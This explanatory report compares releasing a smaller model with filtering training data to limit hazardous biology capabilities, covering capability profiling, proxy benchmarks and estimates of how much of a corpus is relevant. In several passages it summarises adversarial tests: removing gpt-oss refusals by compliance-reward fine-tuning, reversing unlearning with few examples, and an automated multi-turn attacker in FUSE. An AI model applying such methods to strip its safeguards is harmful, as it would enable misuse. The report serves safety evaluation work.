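# Choosing Between a Smaller Model and Filtered Training Data to Limit Hazardous Capabilities

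## The two interventions and when each is available

AI developers have two main ways to keep a dangerous skill out of a model, as opposed to training the model not to use it. They can release a smaller model, which will be weaker at most things, or they can remove the relevant material from the data before training, which is called data filtering. Both methods come up most often in biology, and they apply to language models, such as those behind chatbots, and to biology models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. No published study appears to have tested the choice between the two methods from first measurement to release, so the evidence comes from separate experiments and some steps rest on inference.

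Both interventions target hazardous tasks, meaning those whose success would materially help someone cause serious harm. For example, a person with little laboratory training who is trying to work with a dangerous virus might ask a model why an experiment failed and what to try next. A good answer takes knowledge of the virus and of laboratory technique, as well as the ability to reason from the signs of failure back to a cause. Developers test for similar abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's models on troubleshooting unexpected experimental results and on finding mistakes in biological protocols. OpenAI's internal bar for "High" capability in biology is whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it.

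### Parameters, training and loss

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and the strengths of those connections are the model's parameters, or weights. "Model size" here means the number of parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two language models with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters, so the models are much closer in the number they use at any moment (5.1 billion and 3.6 billion). OpenAI also stored most of the parameters at about four bits each so that the models would fit on cheaper hardware. This shrinks the file but doesn't reduce model size, because the number of parameters stays the same.

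Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in a very large body of text. A protein model may instead fill in missing parts of a sequence. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the same mistakes less likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

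Loss is the measure of the model's mistakes. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Lower is better. Since loss is an average over a chosen body of text, a developer can compute it for virology papers alone and for everything else separately. The two figures together show whether a change has made the model worse at virology in particular or worse all round.

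Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually to adapt the model to a purpose. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone else who has the parameters can fine-tune the model too, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Amazon (2026) released Ergo as an open-weight model on December 1, 2026, for the usual reasons that customers want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and users use the model through a website or a programming interface.

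### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

Many released models will already decline to help with the failed virus experiment. Developers mostly train models to do this by fine-tuning them on examples of refusal or by rewarding refusal, and the knowledge behind the withheld answer stays in the parameters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capability, and adds that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. Wallace and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's own model as a test before its release. After they trained it further with rewards for compliance, it refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

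The developer of a closed model can also screen questions and answers, cut off abusive users and fix weaknesses as they come to light. It loses these defences once it publishes the weights. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after releasing an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall the copies. The risk of an open-weight release therefore depends on what the model can do after a determined person has altered it, and its answers on the day of release are weak evidence of that.

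The same reasoning applies to some extent to closed models, because someone could steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

A limit on capability can also be undone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can restore missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or supplying the knowledge in the prompt, and developers have to test how much effort this takes. An attacker must find the missing material and teach it to the model, whereas removing a refusal gives access to an ability the model already has.

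### The two options in published guidance

Neither intervention is new. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes what a developer could do when tests of a model, or of its weaker predecessors, give alarming results. During training, the developer could change the training methods, including the data, or could scale back and "train a smaller or otherwise weaker model". For deployment, the paper gives a table of things a developer could adjust, such as the number of users and the tools the model may operate. One entry in the table covers both deploying a smaller version of the model and trying to remove dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning.

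The Frontier Model Forum groups current industry practices into five categories: limits on capability, behavioural training, detection of misuse, control of access, and support for defences in wider society. The limits on capability include data filtering, unlearning (training a finished model to suppress particular knowledge), and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Refusal training is a type of behavioural training. The Forum describes unlearning and distillation as exploratory, and says developers currently rely more on safeguards applied after deployment.

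The Forum's list does not include simply making a model smaller. The closest option is distillation, but the Forum has in mind specialised models, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Such a model could be small or large. Both documents list options, and neither compares a smaller model with filtered data.

### Ways to end up with a smaller model

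The simplest route is to plan a small model and train only that. Shevlane and colleagues call this "careful scaling," and it saves the developer the cost of training a large model it may never release.

More often, a developer trains a family of models in several sizes and can decide later which to release. For example, EvolutionaryScale's largest ESM3 protein model has 98 billion parameters. The company offered three sizes through an API but published the weights of only a small one, which has 1.4 billion parameters according to AWS's *EvolutionaryScale’s ESM3, a frontier language model family for biology* (2024). OpenAI, by contrast, published the weights of both gpt-oss models.

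Pruning starts from a large model that already exists. The developer deletes the parameters that contribute least to its predictions, then usually trains the remainder a little further to repair the damage. Distillation also needs an existing large model, the "teacher", whose answers become training material for a smaller "student". Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the reasoning written out by its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones. The developer can choose which of the teacher's answers to train the student on, but the Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear how well distillation prevents harmful capabilities from being reconstructed.

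When a smaller model is trained on the same data as the large one, that data includes the same virology papers. The smaller model may retain less of them and be worse at troubleshooting a failed experiment, but a developer should not describe it as if the virology had been removed.

A less capable model is not necessarily a smaller one. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, over hacking risks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company planned to test new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models first. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it called "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, and said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber capabilities in particular. The announcement does not describe Opus 4.7 as smaller, so this release of a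 weaker model in place of a stronger one is not evidence about the effect of parameter count.

### What a developer can take out of the data

To filter training data, a developer first distinguishes the forget domain, where the model should be weak, from the retain domain, which is everything else. How cleanly the data can be divided between them depends on the unit of removal, and four units are in use or under discussion.

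The coarsest unit of filtering is the source, meaning a whole collection such as an archive of virology journals. A developer can drop a source or reduce its mixing ratio, the share of the training data that comes from it. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss. This approach takes little work because nobody has to read the documents, but it also cuts the vaccine research along with the rest.

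Developers can also filter by document, using an automatic classifier or a list of keywords to find individual papers and web pages to discard while keeping the rest. A long review article with one troubling section must then be kept or discarded as a whole. Filtering by passage removes only the troubling section, but it requires judging many more and much smaller items.

For biology models, the natural unit to filter is the sequence. EvolutionaryScale's notes on its open model, *esm3-sm-open-v1* (ESM3-open), say the company removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The model still learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins. The company also screened for potentially harmful keywords in the component that describes what a protein does. Because ESM3-open is both small and trained on filtered data, its release alone cannot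 show how much each intervention contributed.

With text, errors are hard to avoid at any of these levels. Bengio and colleagues mention the cost of screening such large datasets, the many languages of the internet, and the fact that whether an item is harmful depends on context. Dual use is a separate difficulty, because the paper that helps with the failed experiment may be the one that a vaccine researcher needs. A model can also sometimes reach a dangerous answer by combining information that there was no reason to filter out. The Frontier Model Forum also raises this limitation.

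### Before and after the test

Filtering controls what the model sees in pretraining, so the developer must decide on it before pretraining begins. The developer can wait for test results before choosing among finished models. Shevlane and colleagues do not draw this contrast, but it follows from the order in which developers train and test models.

| Route | Latest point to decide | If the large model has just failed its test |
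|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Before pretraining | Repeat pretraining on the filtered data |
| Train only a small model | Before pretraining | Begin a new, cheaper run |
| Release a smaller sibling | Before release | Test the sibling, if one exists |
| Prune or distil | Before release | Do further training, then test the result |

Suppose the developer tests a new large model and finds that it handles the failed virus experiment too well. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b almost ten times fewer. At that ratio, training both sizes from the outset takes a little over a tenth more compute than training the large one alone. Training the large model, failing the test and starting again with filtered data takes twice as much, before counting the filter itself and the delay. Retraining the small model on filtered data would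 take only about a tenth of the compute of the large run, so filtering late is mainly a problem for developers who insist on the large size.

A developer who filters the data before training has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing earlier models and small experimental ones, extrapolating to the planned run, and repeating the tests at intervals during the run. They acknowledge that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, where extrapolation gives no warning. If tests first raise concern halfway through the run, the developer can still filter the remaining data, but the model will already have learned from the unfiltered first half.

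Developers can reuse a filter, which makes it easier to apply one as a precaution without being sure that the next model would be dangerous. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filter from its earlier model GPT-4o, where it had screened out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Unlearning works on a finished model without full retraining, so it can still be used when it is too late to filter the pretraining data. However, it is a poor substitute for filtering if the weights will be public. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Based on recent evidence, they consider filtering before pretraining more robust.

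Releasing an open-weight model rules out every route in the table, whereas the developer of a closed model can replace it with a smaller or filtered one months later. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to make firm promises about which model they will deploy and when, and to keep the option of switching to a smaller one. That option helps only if the smaller model passes. If it too can explain the failed experiment, the remaining options are a still smaller model, a filtered retraining, or no open release.

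## Measuring what a hazardous task demands and what the model can do

Whether a smaller or filtered model fails a hazardous task depends on what the task requires. If troubleshooting the failed virus experiment mostly requires specialist knowledge, a model without that knowledge will give poor advice however well it reasons. But if the user can paste in the relevant facts, and the hard part is inferring the cause from the symptoms, a model that knows little may still do well. A developer therefore needs to measure how much knowledge and reasoning ability the task requires and how much each candidate model has, ideally in the same units.

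Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a task demands or what a model can do, because the percentage of right answers depends on how hard the questions were. One of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scores 61.8% on the easier part of a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems and 13.3% on the harder part. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in Nature, 2026) describes a method called ADeLe that places tasks and models on common scales. It gives each task a demand profile, listing the level of each ability the task requires, and each model a capability profile covering the same abilities.

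### Scoring the task

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Each runs from 0, for a task that does not need the ability, to 5+. Eleven rubrics cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five cover knowledge of natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. Both can make an item harder without requiring more skill. For example, a question with ten simple additions is easier to get wrong than a question with one. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options scores 75 out of 100.

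In natural science, level 3 is high-school material such as Mendel's laws of inheritance, level 4 is undergraduate material, and level 5+ is graduate study or beyond. In logical reasoning, a level 3 item requires linking several statements over a few steps, and a level 5+ item involves nested conditions and several layers of negation. To make the levels comparable between abilities, Zhou and colleagues tie them to how rare success is among people. At level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets the item right. The group is a thousand people at level 3 and a hundred thousand at level 5.

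OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each item on one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. The full set of items, or battery, has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, which makes 289,944 scores. Five people also scored a sample and settled their differences through the Delphi method, in which judges revise their scores over several rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with this panel averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement was 0.94 for natural-science knowledge and 0.89 for logic. It was lowest, at 0.75, for applied sciences, which include medicine and so matter for many biological tasks.

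A developer can apply the same rubrics to the failed virus experiment. If it does not want to send a detailed description of a hazardous task to another company's model, it can run an open-weight model itself. DeepSeek-V3, which is open-weight, had an agreement of 0.83 with the human panel, almost as high as GPT-4o's. However, Zhou and colleagues checked agreement on ordinary benchmark questions, so a developer would still want biologists to review the scores for a hazardous task.

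### From test results to abilities

To build a capability profile, the developer runs the model on the whole battery and marks each answer right or wrong. Then, for each ability, the developer measures how the success rate falls as the demand for that ability rises.

Most items need several abilities at once. If a model fails an item that requires natural-science knowledge at level 3 and logic at level 5, the failure probably reflects its logic, so counting it against the model's knowledge would be misleading. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure an ability at level *l* using only items that require that ability at exactly level *l* and no other ability at a higher level. They call this a "dominant" slice of the battery. The knowledge curve thus includes an item with knowledge 3 and logic 2 but excludes the one with logic 5.

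For natural-science knowledge, this rule leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. It only partly controls for other demands. An item with knowledge 4 may also require logic 4, so a model that reasons poorly will fail some of these items because of the logic rather than the knowledge they require. Zhou and colleagues considered using only "pure" items, which require a single ability, but found too few of them.

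They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates:

P(success at level *l*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k* × (*l* − *a*)))

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls off as the demand *l* rises, and *a* is the model's ability. When *l* equals *a*, the exponent is zero, so the model's chance of success is one half. In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate *a* as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number if the model almost always succeeds at level 0.

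Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has a natural-science ability of 4.3, which means it gets about half the items at that level right. It gets more of the items below that level right and fewer of those above it.

The ability score does not change with the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would not change. The score also depends only on the model's own answers, not on which other models took the test, so a developer could compare a large model with a smaller model from the same family or a filtered version tested months later. A shortened battery of 6,179 items gives similar profiles, which makes it easier to test several candidates.

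### Which abilities depend on size

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, including five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and four small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The main result for this decision is that knowledge scores mostly followed model size, with very large models scoring high and small and distilled ones scoring lower. Scores for logical and quantitative reasoning rose with chain-of-thought training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The improvement was clear even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the Nature paper, attributes performance on knowledge-heavy tasks to both size and training, so the choice of data may also matter.

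The overall results on the battery show how far reasoning training can make up for size:

| Model | Parameters | Chain-of-thought training | Items answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | No | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 billion | No | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 90 billion | No | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | No | 68% |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | Yes | 35% |
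| R1-distilled Qwen | 7 billion | Yes | 56% |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 14 billion | Yes | 70% |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 32 billion | Yes | 75% |

The distilled model with 14 billion parameters did slightly better than a Llama model almost 30 times its size. The Qwen and Llama models also differ in their pretraining data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but a developer clearly cannot infer a model's overall capability from its parameter count. The comparison within the Llama family is better controlled, and it shows only a small gain from 90 billion to 405 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found that gains leveled off among the largest models in both families for nearly every ability. A modest cut in size may therefore remove very little capability. Experiments that vary size directly provide further evidence on this question.

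If these results carry over to hazardous tasks, using a smaller model should protect better against tasks that depend on knowledge than against tasks that depend on reasoning. A small model with strong reasoning training might be no safer than a larger one on reasoning tasks.

### Finding the binding ability

A developer can now compare the two profiles. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, tested on an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and its surplus in the third does not make up for that. We call the ability with the largest shortfall the binding ability or, if none falls short, the one with the smallest margin over the demand.

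Suppose a hazardous task requires natural-science knowledge at level 5 and logic at level 3, and little else. The developer has trained a large model and a small one, and has given the small one more reasoning training. All the numbers here are invented. The table converts each margin into a chance of success using a simplified version of the curve from the supplement to the Nature paper, with the steepness *k* set to 1.

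| | Natural-science knowledge | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Task demand | 5 | 3 |
| Large model: ability | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Large model: margin | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Large model: chance of success on this ability alone | 62% | 82% |
| Small model: ability | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Small model: margin | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Small model: chance of success on this ability alone | 18% | 95% |

Knowledge is the ability that most limits both models on this task. The large model has just enough of it, and the small one has far too little, even though it reasons better. If the developer wants to keep the large model, it should first try to reduce that model's knowledge. Lowering knowledge by two levels would reduce the knowledge figure from 62% to 18%. Lowering logic by two levels would leave the logic figure at 38% and make the model worse for almost every other use.

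The answer changes if the demands are reversed, with knowledge at 3 and logic at 5. The large model has far more knowledge than it needs but is half a level short on logic, where its chance is 38%. The small model exceeds both demands, with chances of 62% and 73%. Releasing the small model instead of the large one would then make the hazard worse.

An 18% chance may still be too high. A person who can make ten independent attempts at the same question would have an 87% chance of getting at least one good answer. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a model that has never learned a fact will tend to miss it every time. The person would also have to recognise the good answer. Even so, the effect of repeated attempts shows why the 50% point that defines an ability is not a safety threshold. On the simplified curve, the model's ability must be almost three levels below the task's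 demand to bring the chance on a single attempt down to 5%.

The binding ability indicates where to intervene, but not how likely the model is to complete the whole task. To estimate that likelihood, Zhou and colleagues tried averaging the margins on all 18 abilities and the guessing score, using a formula with a setting that controls how much the lowest values pull the average down. The setting that best separated successes from failures gave low values extra weight, but less than a geometric mean would. Using only the worst margin would go further than their results support, because strength in one ability can sometimes partly compensate for weakness in another.

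### How reliable the predictions are

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used random forests, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained one forest for each of the 15 models, using an item's 18 demand levels and guessing score to predict whether the model would succeed on it.

They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong are picked at random, the AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the higher chance of success to the one the model got right. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

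The average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 0.84 on items from familiar tasks. It was 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues held out whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they held out whole benchmarks. In its summary, Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct.

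A hazardous biology task is unlike anything in the battery, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure, and it may be optimistic. At 0.75, the predictor ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. It was even less reliable for some models with reasoning training. On new benchmarks, the Zhou and colleagues preprint gives 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.68 for the distilled model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. A developer considering a small reasoning model would therefore be relying on the method for the kind of model on which it has been least reliable.

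AUROC also weights both kinds of error equally, which a safety decision should not do. A developer that wrongly predicts a model will succeed at a hazardous task may pay for a filter it did not need, while one that wrongly predicts failure may publish a dangerous model it cannot recall. The developer can treat even a modest predicted chance of success as a warning, but with an AUROC of 0.75 that will produce many false alarms.

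On new benchmarks, the predicted and actual success rates typically differed by about four percentage points. This is reassuring for a forecast over thousands of items, but less so for a handful of dangerous ones, where errors have little chance to cancel out.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks this reached an AUROC of about 0.70, not far below the 0.75 for the full profile. The stronger argument for using ADeLe in this decision is that it can indicate why a model is likely to fail, which a single difficulty rating cannot do. A developer can use it to decide which ability to target and which candidates to test, but should not use it in place of testing them.

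### Where the scales are too coarse

Biology shares a single natural-science scale with physics, chemistry, astronomy, earth sciences and ecology, so the scale does not separate knowledge of virology from knowledge of botany. This is a serious limitation for data filtering, which is supposed to remove one without the other. A developer could remove every virology paper from the training data and see almost no change in the natural-science score, because the model would still answer the questions on physics and plant biology. The laboratory and medical side of the task falls partly under applied sciences, a scale that also covers law, business and education.

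Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales, and a developer could write one for virology. It would need a rubric and, at each level, enough test items whose main demand was virology. At the top levels, some of those items would come close to the material the developer was trying to keep out of the model. A filtered model also might not fit the curve well. If a filter removed advanced virology but left the textbook version, the success rate could drop sharply between two levels, and a single ability score would not show where the drop occurred.

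The battery also has little that resembles extended work. It consists of text questions with known answers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the benchmarks require the model to act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps and adapting to what happens. Someone troubleshooting an experiment would report back after each attempt and ask what to try next. A model that can answer separate questions about virology may lose track over a week of such exchanges, or it may do better because it can correct its mistakes.

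None of the 20 benchmarks was built to measure dangerous capabilities. The closest questions cover ordinary science, such as 447 biology questions from a general knowledge test and 380 problems on planning chemical syntheses. The claim that a hazardous task with the same demand profile would be equally hard for a model is an inference from these ordinary questions.

The battery is also less reliable for stronger models because it has very few good items at level 5 and above. o1 already answered 84% of the whole set correctly. Several models have ability scores above 5, which come from extending the curve beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues made the curve fall to zero at a hypothetical level 20, so the best models' scores depend partly on that assumption. A developer with a newer and stronger model would have to add harder items before relying on the model's highest ability scores.

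### Testing hazardous knowledge directly

Because of these gaps, a developer needs to test the hazardous subject itself as well as the general profile. The usual choice is a proxy benchmark, which tests safer knowledge related to the hazardous task. The best known is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It was designed partly to check unlearning, but it can also show whether filtering has worked. The filter has removed specific knowledge if the model's score on the biology questions drops towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, while its scores on general biology stay about the same.

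A high score may overstate what the model could explain to someone, because picking the right answer from four is easier than recalling it unaided. The score may also understate the danger, because the questions do not require the model to plan an experiment or work out why one has failed. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that models get each question only once in WMDP and similar tests, so the results show what a model discloses when asked directly, but not what it discloses under sustained pressure.

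The demand scales could help a developer judge how much a proxy leaves out. Zhou and colleagues did not score WMDP, but they scored GPQA, the graduate-level science test. They found that GPQA mostly demands top-level knowledge, while its reasoning demands centre on level 3. The harder version of the test is harder because it requires more knowledge.

A developer could use the same rubrics to rate the demands of WMDP and of its own hazardous task. If the task required much more logic than the WMDP questions, a low WMDP score would be good evidence that the model lacked the knowledge but weak evidence about the rest of the task. The score would be more informative if knowledge were the main limit on the model's performance. Combining the two methods this way is reasonable given how each works, but it has not been tested.

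### Separating knowledge from the harm of the answer

FUSE, published in September 2026, measures something closer to actual misuse. Jin and colleagues imagine a person with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field and API access to a model. This person can get dangerous help only if the model has the knowledge, the person gets past its safeguards, and the answer is specific enough to act on. FUSE tests each step on the same set of models and reports separate scores for knowledge, defence and harm.

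The knowledge score comes from four-option questions and uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. As in ADeLe, the chance of success depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. FUSE estimates difficulty from how the tested models performed, whereas ADeLe uses a rubric, so FUSE can measure a narrow subject without anyone defining levels for it. But its estimates depend on which models took the test, so a developer comparing the large, small and filtered versions should run them together.

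For the defence score, an automated attacker prompts the model over several turns, adapting to its replies. For the harm score, a language model judge uses a rubric to rate how actionable the compliant answers are. FUSE reports this rating next to the share of requests that produced no compliant answer. Without that share, a model that gave one very dangerous answer in a hundred could get the same harm score as one that gave them every time.

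Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological questions. Newer models knew more in every family, but resisted attack better in only some. Models with similar knowledge also differed widely in how well they resisted attack. When models complied, the severity of their answers did not fall over the period and stayed within an 8.6-point band on a 100-point scale.

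The three scores were only loosely related, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56. These figures are imprecise because they come from 12 models, but they are a reason not to treat a fall in hazardous knowledge as an equal fall in harmful output, so a developer should measure both. Jin and colleagues compared models as their makers offered them, without varying size or training data separately, so their results do not show how using a smaller model or filtering the training data would affect the scores.

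The defence score matters much less for an open-weight release, where neither refusals nor the provider's filters offer lasting protection. Jin and colleagues found that such filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests in one case. The harm score is still useful, but the developer should first remove the refusals from its test copy of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Otherwise, if the model refuses most requests, there will be few answers to rate, and those may not be typical of what it could produce.

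FUSE also leaves out long-running agents and laboratory work, so it does not fill that gap in ADeLe. Three human experts agreed closely when scoring the answers for harm. The automated judge ranked the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but scored them 18.4 points higher on average, so Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models. A developer could use it in the same way to see whether the small model or the filtered one gives less dangerous answers. The developer would need experts to read the answers to decide whether either model is safe enough to release.

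## Finding where the capability comes from in the training data

If a hazardous task depends mostly on specialist knowledge, the developer next needs to know which training data supplies that knowledge. Filtering may be simple if most of the relevant material comes from two journal archives, and much harder if it is scattered over millions of ordinary web pages. An audit should estimate how much of the data is relevant to the task, how concentrated the relevant material is in a few sources, how often the important facts repeat, and how much of the material benign tasks also need.

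### Deciding what counts as relevant

How much of the data counts as hazardous depends heavily on the definition used. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied keyword filters of three strengths to CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the broadest 70.40%. Keywords are also imprecise because, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out, hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

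The developer therefore needs a written rule based on the task. One possible starting point is *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 prompts for testing whether models refuse the right biology questions. Its tiers separate the rare knowledge linked to catastrophic risks from broader dual-use research and from benign biology close to the boundary. For the failed virus experiment, the rule might include documents that would help someone diagnose the failure and exclude those that merely mention the virus. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the WMDP biology questions cover six topics, and reviewers could also tag each relevant document with one of them. The developer could then compare the data on each topic with the questions the model later gets right.

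### Estimating the share from a sample

Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, but reading a few thousand documents can give a usable estimate. Suppose the corpus has 100 million documents and a broad keyword list flags 2 million of them. Biologists read a random sample of the flagged documents and another of the unflagged ones. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
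| Share of the corpus | 2% | 98% |
| Documents read | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents found | 200 | 2 |
| Rate in the sample | 40% | 0.1% |

The estimated share is the two rates weighted by the size of each group:

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.0090, or about 0.9% of the corpus

The standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

√(0.02² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500 + 0.98² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 2,000) = 0.0008

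Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about 0.16 percentage points either way, or 0.74% to 1.06%. If the biologists had read 2,500 documents drawn from the whole corpus without using the keyword list, the range would have been more than twice as wide, at 0.37 points either way.

This formula is unreliable for the unflagged documents because only two relevant ones were found. An exact calculation puts the true rate among unflagged documents between 0.012% and 0.36%, which raises the top of the overall range to nearly 1.2%. The keyword list could therefore have missed anywhere from 12,000 to 350,000 relevant documents. This number matters more than the total to a developer planning to filter by keyword, because the model would still train on the missed documents. Even if a sample of 2,000 unflagged documents contained no relevant ones, the 95% upper limit would be about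 three divided by the sample size, or 0.15%, which is still 147,000 documents.

These ranges account only for random sampling error. Biologists will also disagree about what is relevant, so at least two should read some of the same documents.

The reviewers can estimate the benign overlap at the same time. If 150 of the 200 relevant documents in the flagged sample would also help a vaccine researcher or a clinician, the overlap is 75%, give or take six points. Discarding whole documents would then remove a lot of useful biology text, which would give the developer more reason to filter by passage or consider a smaller model.

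The developer must also convert document counts into token counts to get the mixing ratio, because long papers contribute more tokens than short web pages. A source used three times in training counts three times.

### Where the material sits and how often it repeats

Sorting the relevant documents by source shows whether they are concentrated enough for the developer to filter by source, or whether the developer must judge each document.

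Counting how often a particular fact appears is harder than searching for a name. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) annotates English Wikipedia so that a search can find passages about a person, place or thing even where the text refers to it indirectly, for example as "the team". This search beat ordinary text search for between 66% and 80% of the subjects tested. More than 97% of the passages it returned were correct, compared with as few as 27% for text search. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take the same machine almost four years, so a developer would probably annotate only the most suspect sources.

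Even a perfect count of the documents about a fact can understate what the model has to learn from. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that documents about other facts may contain enough information for a model to work out the answer or make an educated guess.

The raw count also means little without the size of the corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less. The larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to memorise a text.

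The timing of the insertions also mattered. When they appeared only in the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion parameters had forgotten them by the end. This suggests that filtering may still help a developer who starts it partway through a run, although a larger model may forget less, and a model may relearn forgotten material faster than it would learn material it never saw.

### Critical sizes and critical shares

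Once a developer knows how common the relevant facts are, it can ask whether a model of a given size would learn them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that the answer can change abruptly. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts into sentences with varied wording. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To test whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly. Because the people were fictional, the models could have learned these facts only from the biographies.

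In one experiment, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters each trained on 32 billion tokens, and 320,000 biographies made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. At every percentage, the smallest models recalled almost nothing from the biographies, but above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when the biographies made up less of the data.

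Gu and colleagues then kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the mixing ratio. They ran each setting three times:

| Biographies' share of the training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

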